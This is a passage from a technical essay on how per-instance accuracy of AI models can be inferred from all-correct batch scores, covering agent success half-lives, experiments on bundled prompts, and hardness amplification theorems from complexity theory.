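P(all correct) = P(first right) × P(second right, given the first) × … × P(tenth right, given the first nine)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds with or without independence. The tenth root of 35% is therefore the geometric mean of these ten chances, each given that the model has made no mistake so far. An all-correct rate doesn't measure how the model does after a mistake.

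That gap matters if one mistake makes others more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments on multi-step tasks in which earlier errors raised the rate of later ones, at least for models that didn't reason before answering. Qwen3 in its thinking mode stayed fairly stable even at the hundredth turn. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of ten equations until its first mistake, and a 50% chance after that. It still gets all ten right 35% of the time, but its mean per-item accuracy is 76%.

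An evaluator who has kept the individual answers can count the correct ones. Even the number of correct answers in each batch is enough to distinguish the two-topic example from one with independent answers. If every instance has an independent 90% chance of being answered correctly, 39% of batches contain exactly nine correct answers and only 0.2% contain five or fewer. In the two-topic example, about 48% contain five or fewer.

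Another check is to score only the first five answers in each batch. Under the simple formula, the all-correct rate for five instances is the square root of the rate for ten, or 59%. With the two topics, it is 39%. In a bundled prompt, this check still does not measure how the model would do on an instance alone, because the other instances stay in the prompt.

### Half-lives for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to long tasks, with time in place of the number of instances. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute is the same however far it has got. The minutes are those a human expert would need, not the agent's own. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

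S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and making it ten times as long raises that chance to the tenth power. An agent that completes 35% of ten-hour tasks would therefore complete 90% of one-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt.

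Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which METR's data could test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Exponential curves also seemed to fit METR's success rates about as well as METR's own logistic curves, with one fewer parameter. Ord presented this as suggestive and called for a formal comparison.

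The 50% and 80% horizons have both doubled about every seven months, but this is no evidence that an agent's hazard is constant during a task. Ord pointed out that the horizons would grow at the same rate if each agent's hazard were constant and newer agents' hazards halved every seven months. But in the web version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he notes that they also grow at the same rate whenever the hazard falls by the same factor at every point in a task.

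A constant-hazard model fits the human results poorly. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would succeed on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart mixed people of different ability.

### Why Ord changed his mind

In February 2026, Ord accepted that the hazard is probably not constant for AI agents either. His post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* responds to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

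S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, a lower value means that the hazard falls, and a higher one means that it rises. Hamilton's estimates of κ were mostly around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord was persuaded because the estimate for every AI model was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

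The change greatly lowers the estimated success rates on shorter tasks. With κ = 0.6, an agent that completes 35% of ten-hour tasks would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks, compared with 90% under a constant hazard. Its 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, rather than about a seventieth. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, and that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

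### A mix of easy and hard tasks

The hazard can appear to fall over time even if it is constant on every task. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent then completes 71% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 6% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent completes 25% of them, nearly all easy. The curve flattens because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly easy ones, just as fully correct batches came mostly from the easy topic, and not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

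Ord raised this possibility in his 2025 essay, and Zhao states it precisely. If the 80% horizon on a METR-style logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards could all have produced the curve. Adding more tasks with one run each would not show which of the three did.

Repeated runs could show whether the hazard within a task is constant, falling or rising. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a task as to succeed once on a similar task twice as long. In the mix above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 55% of one-hour tasks and completes 55% of two-hour tasks on a single try. For the single task to be equally hard, it has to be more than twice as long if hazards fall within tasks, and less than twice as long if they rise.

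Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The results from the newer release are less clear. The same comparison was possible for five models, and three of them showed a rising hazard, but none of ten models did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured.

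Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría of four successes in a row. If the hazard on each task were constant, the 50% horizon for four successes would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. The study found it to be only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which is again evidence against a falling hazard.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising hazard might also mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Hamilton's curve still predicts an agent's success on a random task of a given length better than a constant hazard does, but it is weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work. To test whether they do, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running agents repeatedly on each version.

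## What happens to accuracy when instances share a prompt

The tenth root of 35% estimates how often the model solves an instance under the test's conditions. If the evaluator put several instances in one prompt, the model might do better on the same instance alone. Experiments that give models the same problems alone and in bundles show how large the difference can be and suggest some reasons for it.

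### Losses on hard and easy problems

In *REST*, Pan and colleagues tested more than 30 reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and logic. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Each bundle contained s consecutive questions from a benchmark, and the next bundle started one question later, wrapping round at the end. With s = 3, the ten equations would give the bundles 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and so on up to 10-1-2. Every question appeared s times, once in each position, so no position got harder questions than another.

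The score is per-item accuracy, which would stay the same at every bundle size if bundling had no effect. Pan and colleagues used bundles of 3 to 12 questions for the easiest benchmarks, 3 to 9 for those of medium difficulty and 2 to 5 for the hardest. The bundled scores in the table are averages over four sizes.

| Model | Benchmark | Alone | Bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 96.2% | 96.2% |
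| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 (harder maths problems) | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME24 (the 2024 AIME competition) | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| Distilled 32B model | MATH500 | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| Distilled 7B model | MATH500 | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GSM8K | 84.9% | 47.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 lost almost no accuracy on grade-school problems, even with twelve in a prompt. On AIME24, its accuracy fell to 66.7% with two problems in the prompt and 31.3% with five. The five-problem score understates its accuracy on AIME problems given one at a time by 50 points.

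The two distilled models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored within two points of each other on MATH500 when given one problem at a time and 22 points apart when given problems in bundles. Pan and colleagues count this as a strength of their method. But bundling can also hide a difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, scored 77.6% on single problems and 65.8% on bundles. It was 15 points behind the distilled 7B model on single problems and only one point behind on bundles.

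Bundling raised some scores. On GPQA-Diamond, both sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, gained about six points. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, and chance may account for part of the gain. The same models scored very poorly on bundled GSM8K. GPT-OSS-120B scored 47.7% there, below its 60.3% on bundled AIME24 problems, which are far harder. The GSM8K bundles were larger, but DeepSeek-R1 scored well on them. A fault in how the model presented its answers, or in how the scoring program found them, seems more likely than an inability to do grade-school arithmetic when problems are bundled. Pan and colleagues classified the failures of several models, but not those of GPT-OSS.

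### Missing answers and missing work

A bundled answer can count as wrong even if the model's reasoning was right. For the distilled 7B model on MATH500, 33.2% of the bundled answers were wrong. Mistakes in reasoning accounted for 17.0 percentage points of that. Another 10.4 points came from questions the model never answered, and 4.7 from questions where it reached one answer in its working but gave a different one at the end. In one published example of this last kind, the model was asked for the number of paths across an 8 × 8 grid that change direction exactly four times, and it worked out the right answer, 294. In its final summary, it replaced the question with one about rearranging the letters of a word and answered 12.

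About half of the wrong answers were therefore not reasoning errors. The rate of reasoning errors was still 17%, more than twice the model's total error rate of 7% on single problems. Bundling made the model's reasoning worse and also lost answers that it might have got right.

The scoring program also missed some answers because, by default, it searched the output for a fixed format. When Pan and colleagues used a language model to find the answers instead, the distilled 32B model's bundled score on MATH500 rose from 89.0% to 92.2%. The model scored 94.6% when given each problem alone, so the change removed more than half of the apparent loss, unless better extraction would also have raised the 94.6%. On AIME24, where bundling had lowered the model's score by 20 points, the same change recovered only about one point.

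Showing models how to lay out their answers also helped on some benchmarks. A worked example of three questions followed by three solutions raised OpenR1-Qwen-7B's bundled accuracy on AMC23, another maths competition, from 54.1% to 64.6%, recovering about a third of the accuracy it had lost to bundling. On AIME24 and AIME25, the example made most of the five models slightly worse. Pan and colleagues conclude that the losses come mainly from limits in the models' reasoning. That is plausible for the hardest problems, but on the easier ones much of the loss may come from presentation and scoring.

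Another possible explanation is the output limit, which was 32,000 tokens for a reasoning model whether the prompt contained one problem or nine. When Pan and colleagues raised it to 128,000 for the two distilled models, bundled accuracy on AIME24 barely changed, going from 16.5% to 16.2% for the 7B model and from 52.5% to 52.8% for the 32B model. So these two models did not fail mainly because they ran out of tokens, though the check did not include DeepSeek-R1 itself or the commercial models.

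A higher token limit doesn't make a model use more tokens, however. The distilled 7B model took an average of 694 seconds to answer one AIME24 problem alone and 1,131 seconds to answer a bundle of five, or 226 seconds per problem. If time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens written, the model wrote about a third as many tokens for each bundled problem as for a problem on its own. This may partly explain its lower accuracy on bundles, and running the same problems alone with a third of the tokens would show how much.

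Less reasoning on each problem doesn't always lower accuracy. In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, models reasoned far less on each problem when problems were bundled, but their average accuracy rose slightly. Those tests covered a wider range of tasks, and on many of them the models may have been using more tokens than they needed.

### Why later problems suffer more

Every question appears in every position, so *REST* can measure the effect of position directly. The table gives the distilled 32B model's accuracy on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the competition.

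| Problems in the prompt | First problem | Second problem | Last problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 46.7% | 20.4% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 12.1% | 1.3% |

This model's accuracy falls sharply on problems it reaches after working on another. It loses little accuracy on the first problem when seven others follow, so the longer list of questions is not the main cause. The distilled 7B model does much worse even on the first problem, with 7.5% accuracy on the first of five AIME25 problems against 35.4% when problems are given alone. Working on earlier problems can't explain that loss, since the model hadn't yet worked on any.

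Pan and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy loss to overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning long after it could have answered. In bundles of five AIME24 problems, the distilled 7B model typically used 9,987 tokens on the first problem, while GPT-OSS-120B, which did far better in bundles, used 2,108. A comparison of two 1.5-billion-parameter models gives stronger evidence. Both scored 83.4% on MATH500 when given one problem at a time, but one of them, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, had been trained with a reward for short reasoning. In bundles of nine, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scored 67.1% and the other model scored 22.4%.

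If the first problem simply used up the space, the higher token limit should have helped, but it didn't. The model may instead have learned to stop after a certain amount of text, even when it has problems left to solve. Training for brevity also doesn't always help. On GSM8K, a 7B model trained for brevity fell from 88.0% when problems were given alone to 80.4% when they were bundled, while the distilled 7B model without that training fell by less than half a point.

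Pan and colleagues also report efficiency, the share of a model's tokens that it needed to reach its first correct answer. Their formula counts a wrong final answer as zero, so a model with low accuracy must also have low efficiency, and the measure can't show independently that wasted tokens cause the errors. Under this formula, efficiency can't exceed accuracy, yet they report an efficiency of 14.2% for the distilled 7B model at a bundle size where its accuracy was 5.8%.

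Another proposed mechanism is interference, in which work on one problem disturbs work on the next. Pan and colleagues give an example from the distilled 7B model, which shows that interference can happen but not how often. The model solved a game about removing tokens by considering remainders after division by 5, then applied the same idea to a question about the chance of winning a lottery, where it was irrelevant.

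They looked for more general evidence in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text influences the next token. While the distilled 7B model wrote its answer to the last problem in a bundle, 25.4% of its attention went to its working on earlier problems. It lost 69.5% of its accuracy on AIME24 when problems were bundled. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 2.1% and 40.6%. But OpenR1-Qwen-7B gave 27.0% of its attention to earlier working and lost 43.6% of its accuracy, hardly more than Qwen3-8B. The link between attention and lost accuracy is weak because there are only five models and one is such a large exception. The comparison also can't show which causes the other.

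Pan and colleagues compared bundles of MATH500 problems from one branch of mathematics with mixed bundles, and found differences of less than 0.6 points for four models. Single-branch bundles should do worse if similar problems interfere with each other most, and better if changing subject is the difficulty. Similarity at the level of whole subjects, such as algebra or number theory, therefore makes almost no difference. Two problems that differ only in a few numbers might still interfere, which this test would not detect.

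Errors may also cause further errors. In the multi-step experiments from *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier mistakes raised the rate of later ones, at least for models that didn't reason before answering. This effect may not carry over to bundles of unrelated problems, where a wrong answer to one problem gives no false information about the next. The decline in accuracy by position fits error propagation, overthinking and interference equally well. To separate them, an experimenter could write a solution to the first problem into the model's output, correct in half the runs and wrong in the other half, with the same length in both. A difference in accuracy on the second problem would then come from the error itself.

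### Short answers and older models

If long reasoning causes most of the loss, accuracy should fall less when the bundled tasks need little reasoning. Results from an earlier generation of models fit this. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, on six classification benchmarks, with tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A prompt held up to 100 short texts, or up to 50 pairs of texts. Average accuracy was 75.5% when each item had its own prompt and 72.3% when items shared one.

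They also found no clear effect of position, in contrast to *REST*. The kinds of mistake barely changed. The distribution of errors across labels differed significantly between single and bundled prompts in only 9 of 180 comparisons, or 5%, which is what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. So in 2024 it was reasonable to treat a bundled score on simple classification as a slightly low estimate of the single-prompt score. But they found that models had more trouble with prompts that mixed reasoning problems from different benchmarks.

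The answer format affected accuracy more than putting several texts in one prompt did. In *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) gave the models the same texts but asked them to list the numbers of the texts that fit each label. This requires the same judgements as labelling the texts in order, but accuracy was 12.1 points lower on average. When each label had a separate prompt, accuracy was 32.0 points lower, and the models often put a text under two labels or under none.

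The models could do both parts of the task separately. When the researchers replaced each news text with its correct label, leaving only the listing, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 scored close to 100%. Accuracy fell when the models had to combine the two. For batches of ten, the researchers also had the models classify all the texts before listing the numbers. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 66.1%, still well below the 74.3% for plain labelling. An evaluator who had used only the listing format would have underestimated how well these models classify a single text.

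### Large batches of easy tasks

Models also fail at easy tasks when enough instances share a prompt. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models on eight tasks, such as deciding whether a number is odd, whether "apple" means the company or the fruit, and what language a paragraph is in. Batches ranged from 2 to 2,000 instances, or up to 200 for long news articles. The researchers kept only instances that models had solved when given one at a time, but they ran this check on only nine of the sixteen models. The other seven, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are mostly stronger and would probably have solved nearly all of these instances too.

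With fewer than 50 instances per prompt, average success stayed above 60% on every task except arithmetic. All models did noticeably worse above 200 instances. None succeeded more than 40% of the time at 1,000, and all were below 20% at 2,000. Averaged over all sizes and tasks, GPT-5 did best at 81.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60.3%. Shuffling the instances made little difference.

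Because these success rates depend only on the total, some failures are errors of counting or format. To identify them, Chen and colleagues had the twelve cheaper models write out an answer for every instance before the total. Above 100 instances, a quarter to nearly half of the failures combined wrong individual answers with a wrong total. At 2,000 instances, nearly 30% of outputs were unreadable to the scoring program. The limit of 20,000 output tokens, the same for every batch size, may have contributed, since it leaves only ten tokens per instance at 2,000 instances.

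For some models, mistakes on individual instances can explain only a small part of the failures. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the total, it failed to give the right one in 62.3% of runs. When it had to list its individual answers, only 13.4% of runs contained a wrong answer. The figures come from different prompts, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that this model is much better at judging a review than its totals imply.

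Models rarely warned that a batch was too large. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the output omitted some instances, nearly always in batches of 500 or more. The model suggested splitting the work into smaller batches in only 27 of those 171 runs, and 19 of the 27 were GPT-5 Nano runs.

Adding instances also lengthens the prompt, and long prompts can lower accuracy on their own. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences about grass, sky and sun to every instance, which raised the average instance length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates hardly changed for a given number of instances. They also compared batches of unusually long and unusually short instances. Overall, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of instances and −0.37 with prompt length. Among batches of the same size, the correlation with length stayed between −0.12 and 0.12.

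The number of instances therefore seems to matter much more than the length of the text, at least up to the sizes tested. However, the added sentences were repetitive and easy to ignore, so the experiment shows only that extra text does little harm when it adds no work. Each additional film review needs another judgement and changes the total the model has to keep. This fits the position results in *REST*, where the unread problems below the first one did little to reduce accuracy on it.

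Chen and colleagues ran their tests in March 2026, so their results don't cover models released since. *REST* suggests that stronger models lose less accuracy but still lose some. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in that paper, scored 96.7% on both AIME24 and AIME25 when given problems alone, but 87.9% and 75.1% when given them in bundles. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 and 32 points on the same two tests. A newer model might lose nothing on AIME problems and still lose a lot on harder ones, just as DeepSeek-R1 was unaffected on GSM8K but not on AIME.

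### Comparing the decline with pᵏ

The success rate can fall on larger batches even if instances don't affect each other. If a model gets each instance right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all k instances right with probability pᵏ, even in separate runs. Suppose a model gets one instance in 1,000 wrong, at random, and always adds up correctly. It would get 90% of batches of 100 entirely right, 82% of batches of 200, 37% of batches of 1,000 and 14% of batches of 2,000. This is close to the pattern that Chen and colleagues describe for the strongest models, so the collapse at large sizes could occur without interference. Their filter could not have excluded such a model, because solving an instance once doesn't show that the error rate on it is below one in 1,000.

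Errors in individual answers came in clusters. Grok 4 Fast made at least one error in 22.4% of its runs. Independent errors at a rate of about one in 1,000 would produce roughly that share across the batch sizes tested, but the average failed run would contain fewer than two errors. The actual average was 117. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 errors per failed run, which is also more than independence would predict. Something therefore went wrong with the batch as a whole. One possible cause is a slip in the numbering. If a model skips review 300 and gives every later review its neighbour's label, hundreds of labels may be wrong even though the model judged each review correctly.

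*REST* also reports per-item scores, which would not decline in bundled prompts if pᵏ reasoning held. DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K barely declined, from 96.2% alone to 95.8% in bundles of twelve. On AIME24, however, its score fell from 81.7% alone to 31.3% in bundles of five. At 81.7% per problem, separate runs would get all five problems in a random bundle right about 36% of the time. The all-correct rate in bundled prompts can't be higher than the 31.3% per-item score, so it must be below pᵏ.

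DeepSeek-R1's results on MATH500 are close to the running example. The model solved 97.0% of the problems alone but 88.8% in bundles of nine. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine right in 76% of batches run separately and 34% of bundles. An evaluator who knew only the 34% and took its ninth root would recover the bundled accuracy of 88.8%. Using that to estimate the error rate on a single problem would give 11%, when the actual rate was 3%. If the batches of ten in the running example were bundled prompts, the 90% derived from the 35% may be too low for the same reason.

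### The same instances alone and bundled

To test whether a model fails an instance in a bundle because it can't solve it, an evaluator can run each instance several times alone and several times in bundles, then compare its success rates. The bundles should be new random combinations each time. In *REST*, a question always has the same neighbours, so one very long or confusing problem may affect the same few questions in every run.

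Repeated runs matter because chance alone can make bundling appear to reduce accuracy. If a model solves an instance half the time, whether alone or bundled, a single comparison will show it solved alone but failed in the bundle a quarter of the time. Selecting only instances that the model has solved once makes this worse, since that success may have been lucky. The evaluator should therefore rerun the selected instances alone and use the new runs as the baseline.

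The token budget per instance also needs to match. If an instance alone may use 10,000 tokens, a bundle of ten should be allowed 100,000, so that the limit doesn't favour the single runs. But a model may not use the extra allowance, as the distilled 7B model's running times suggest. A third set of runs should therefore give the model each instance alone, limited to the number of tokens it used on that instance in the bundle.

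If a model solves 90% of instances alone, 75% alone with the smaller budget, and 65% in bundles, then doing less work accounts for 15 of the 25 points lost and sharing the prompt accounts for the other 10. The 15 points may be an overestimate, because cutting a model off mid-reasoning is harsher than letting it plan a short answer. If the model has an effort setting, the evaluator can lower that instead. Recording skipped and unreadable answers separately would also show how many of the other 10 points were lost for reasons other than failing to solve the problem.

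The test needs many runs to be informative about a single instance. If the model solves equation 8, 3(x − 2) = 24, in nine of ten runs alone and in four of ten bundles, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 17 even if bundling had no effect. If it solves the equation in 90 of 100 runs alone and in 40 of 100 bundles, the failures in bundles clearly don't show that it can't solve the equation. If it almost never solves the equation alone either, even with the full budget, the bundled failures point to a real limit in its ability to solve that equation.

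## What hardness amplification theorems prove about one instance

Comparing a model's results on single instances with its results on bundles requires access to the model. Someone who has only the 35% score can still draw a conclusion about single instances, even without assuming that the model's answers are independent. That conclusion comes from hardness amplification, a branch of computational complexity theory that studies when solving many instances together is much harder than solving one.

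Hardness amplification grew out of cryptography. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that every definition of security requires any efficient attack to succeed only with very small probability. Many convenient problems are only moderately hard, so an attacker might fail on just one instance in ten. One remedy is to make the attacker solve many random instances at once. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed in effect that this works for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

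### The direct product theorem

Let f(x) be the right answer to instance x. The direct product of f is the task of answering k instances at once:

fᵏ(x₁, …, x_k) = (f(x₁), …, f(x_k))

The direct product theorem concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (2020) gives a version in which, if no small circuit computes f on more than a fraction 1 − d of instances, then no small circuit computes fᵏ on more than roughly (1 − d)ᵏ of batches of k instances. For example, if every small circuit fails on at least 10% of instances, no small circuit gets more than about 35% of batches of ten entirely right.

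For a solver that handles each instance separately, this follows from multiplying the per-instance success rates. But the theorem also covers solvers that make all their mistakes in the same batches. Suppose a model gets every answer right in a random 35% of its runs and every answer wrong in the rest. Its per-item accuracy is 35%, so if its answers were independent, it would get only 0.003% of batches entirely right. The theorem still holds, because anyone who can recognise a right answer can rerun the model until it gives one, and so solve nearly every instance.

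The single-instance solver built from a batch solver needs more computation than the batch solver does. *Nondeterministic Direct Product Reductions and the Success Probability of SAT Solvers* (Drucker, 2013) gives a version in which a batch solver with success rate a yields a single-instance solver that is larger by a factor of about ln(1/a)/a, ignoring constants. That factor is about 3 for a success rate of 35% and about 14 million for a success rate of one in a million. Drucker also mentions a stronger conjecture, which would let the solver for a batch of k instances be k times as large as the single-instance solver, but Shaltiel showed that it fails badly.

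In some restricted settings, batching provably saves almost no work. *Direct Product Theorems for Randomized Query Complexity* (Ben-David and Blais, 2025) measures an algorithm's work only by the number of input bits it reads. When the inputs come from the hardest distribution, solving n instances with success rate γⁿ takes n times as many reads as solving one with success rate γ, up to a constant factor. This result doesn't carry over to language models, because most of their work is computation rather than reading the problem.

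### Hiding one instance in a batch

Complexity theorists prove direct product theorems in reverse. They assume a solver that does well on random batches and use it to build a solver for one instance. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, describe the standard procedure. For equation 8, 3(x − 2) = 24, and batches of ten, it works like this:

1. Draw ten equations at random from the pool.
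2. Pick one of the ten positions at random and replace the equation there with equation 8.
3. Give the whole batch to the solver.
4. Read off the answer in equation 8's position and ignore the other nine.

If the hidden equation is drawn at random from the pool, these batches have the same distribution as the ones in the evaluation. The solver therefore gets 35% of them entirely right, averaged over all the equations someone might hide. For batches that hide equation 8, the rate could be much higher or lower.

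Each call needs new companions. Aggarwal and Kwan (2025) explain in *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Matrix-Vector Multiplication* that repeating the same input and checking the answers isn't enough, because a solver with a good average success rate can still hardly ever succeed on some inputs, and repeating one of those could take a huge number of attempts. If equation 8 had the same nine companions every time, it might be in a batch that the model always fails. New companions put it in many different batches, and the theorems show that only a limited share of instances can fail in nearly all of their batches.

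The companions also have to come from the same source as in the evaluation, and the theorems assume that the evaluator drew the instances independently. In the earlier two-topic example, the model would get only about 1.3% of batches entirely right if the companions came from both topics, so the 35% would imply almost nothing.

### What a rate of 35% guarantees

A short calculation limits how many instances this procedure can do badly on. Suppose a share d of the pool consists of bad instances, meaning that when any one of them is hidden in a random batch, the probability of getting the whole batch right is below t.

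A fully correct batch contains either no bad instances or at least one. A share (1 − d)ᵏ of all batches contain none. For a random position, the chance that it holds a bad instance and the whole batch is right is less than d·t. Adding this up over the k positions gives

P(all correct) ≤ (1 − d)ᵏ + k·d·t

The derivation makes no assumption about how the model's answers depend on each other. With k = 10 and d = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.107 + 2t. The all-correct rate is 0.35, so t must be above 0.12. Therefore, at least 80% of the instances in the pool must have a success rate of 12% or more per call.

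Someone who can check answers can make up for a low success rate by making more calls. At 12% per call, the chance of at least one right answer in 20 calls is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. The table gives the guarantee for other shares of the pool.

| Share of instances covered | Minimum chance of success per call | Calls for a 99% chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.1% | 36 |
| 85% | 10.2% | 43 |
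| 88% | 6.0% | 75 |
| 90% | 0.13% | about 3,500 |

We can't infer anything about the remaining 10% or so of instances from the all-correct rate, because a model that always solves about 90% of the pool and never solves the rest would have the same rate.

A better calculation cannot improve on the 12% either. Suppose a fifth of the equations are hard. Then 10.7% of random batches contain no hard equation and 26.8% contain exactly one. Suppose also that the model gets every equation right in all the batches with no hard equation and in nine tenths of those with exactly one, and gets the hard equations wrong in all other batches. Its all-correct rate is then about 35%, but it solves a hard equation hidden in a random batch only 12% of the time. A real model might behave a little like this if it has enough tokens for one hard equation among nine easy ones, but not for two.

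The root estimate of 90% is a stronger claim than the guarantee, because it is about a single call and needs no checker. The guarantee for 20 calls implies a success rate of at least 74% on a random instance (92% on the 80% of instances it covers). If the evaluator drew the instances at random and used separate runs, the 90% estimate is right and the guarantee adds nothing. The guarantee is useful for bundled prompts, where the model's mistakes may cluster.

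### Larger batches

The factor k makes the simple bound weak for large batches. If a model got 35% of batches of 390 entirely right, the bound would guarantee a success rate of only 0.45% per call for 80% of the instances. Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu have a better argument for such cases, which Aggarwal and colleagues restate. For a batch solver with success rate a, the procedure succeeds with probability at least (1 − c)·a per call on at least a share 1 − d of the instances, provided that

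2e^(−kc²d/8) ≤ c·a

Here c is the fraction of the success rate that one is willing to give up. With a = 0.35 and c = 1/2, the condition requires k·d to be about 78, so covering 80% of the instances takes batches of about 390. The guaranteed success rate per call is then 17.5%, almost 40 times the rate from the simple bound.

The proof relies on large random batches having similar compositions. If a fifth of the pool is hard, most batches of 390 contain close to 78 hard instances. The batches that the solver gets right must also contain close to 78, unless they are so rare that they could all be unusual. Hard instances therefore appear in successful batches almost as often as in the pool.

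At k = 10, the lemma implies nothing about the running example because small batches vary too much in composition. Even with c = d = 1, which would make the guarantee worthless, the left-hand side is 0.57 and the right-hand side is only 0.35, and smaller values of c and d widen the gap.

Theorists mostly use the lemma when success is very rare and batches are huge. If a solver gets one batch in a million right, they would need batches of about 49,000 to cover 99% of the instances. The procedure would succeed half as often as the solver, so it would need around two million calls to find one right answer.

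### Recognising the right answer

Twenty calls may give many different answers to equation 8, 3(x − 2) = 24, and only two or three of the calls may be right. Substituting each answer into the equation shows that x = 10 is correct. Substitution is a checker, a procedure that can tell whether a proposed answer is correct.

Some much harder problems also have a shortcut for checking answers. Aggarwal and colleagues study learning parity with noise, a problem that underlies several encryption schemes. The solver must find a secret string of bits from many equations about it, some of which are false. Finding the string is hard, but checking a guess is easy because a wrong string normally disagrees with many more of the equations than the right one. Classifying film reviews has no such shortcut, since checking that a review is positive means judging it again.

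Without a checker, the model's answers may not show which answer is right. Suppose a test asks for the month in batches of ten dates such as 03/04/2026, and the answer key puts the day first. A model reads all ten dates with the day first in 35% of batches, reads them with the month first in another 35%, and gives nonsense answers in the rest. Its all-correct rate is 35%, but nobody could tell from its answers alone whether 03/04 should be April or March.

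In *Uniform direct product theorems*, Impagliazzo, Jaiswal, Kabanets and Wigderson show that a solver with success rate a on batches of k instances can still be used to produce a short list of candidate solvers for single instances. With probability at least 3/4, the list includes a good candidate, whose error rate is at most proportional to ln(1/a)/k. The length of the list is at most proportional to 1/a. For the dates, the list might contain one solver that puts the day first and one that puts the month first.

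Choosing the right candidate takes outside information, which theorists call advice. A theorem about circuits only needs a good circuit to exist, and that circuit can have the advice built in. A uniform algorithm is one procedure that works for all inputs without hand-picked advice. The standard proofs of the direct product theorem don't apply to uniform algorithms, according to *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH*. For some problems, a procedure called a selector can choose the right candidate, which makes the result fully uniform.

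An evaluator who knows the answers to some instances can use those instances instead. For the dates, one known answer is enough to choose between the two readings.

### Using instances with known answers

*Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, by Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, uses known answers to avoid needing a checker for the new instance. It studies puzzles whose maker can check an answer but whose solver may not be able to, such as CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. Benchmarks are similar, because only the evaluator has the answer key.

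The procedure puts the new instance x in a batch with nine random instances whose answers are known. It calls the solver repeatedly, replacing the nine known instances with nine new ones each time, until the solver answers all nine correctly. It then accepts the solver's answer to x without checking it.

With x in the first position, let u(x) be the chance that the answers to its nine companions are right, and w(x) the chance that all ten answers are right. The accepted answer is then right with probability w(x)/u(x). The average of w(x) over the pool is the all-correct rate, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If u(x) is never above 0.9⁹, or about 39%, the average of w(x)/u(x) is at least 0.9¹⁰/0.9⁹, or 90%.

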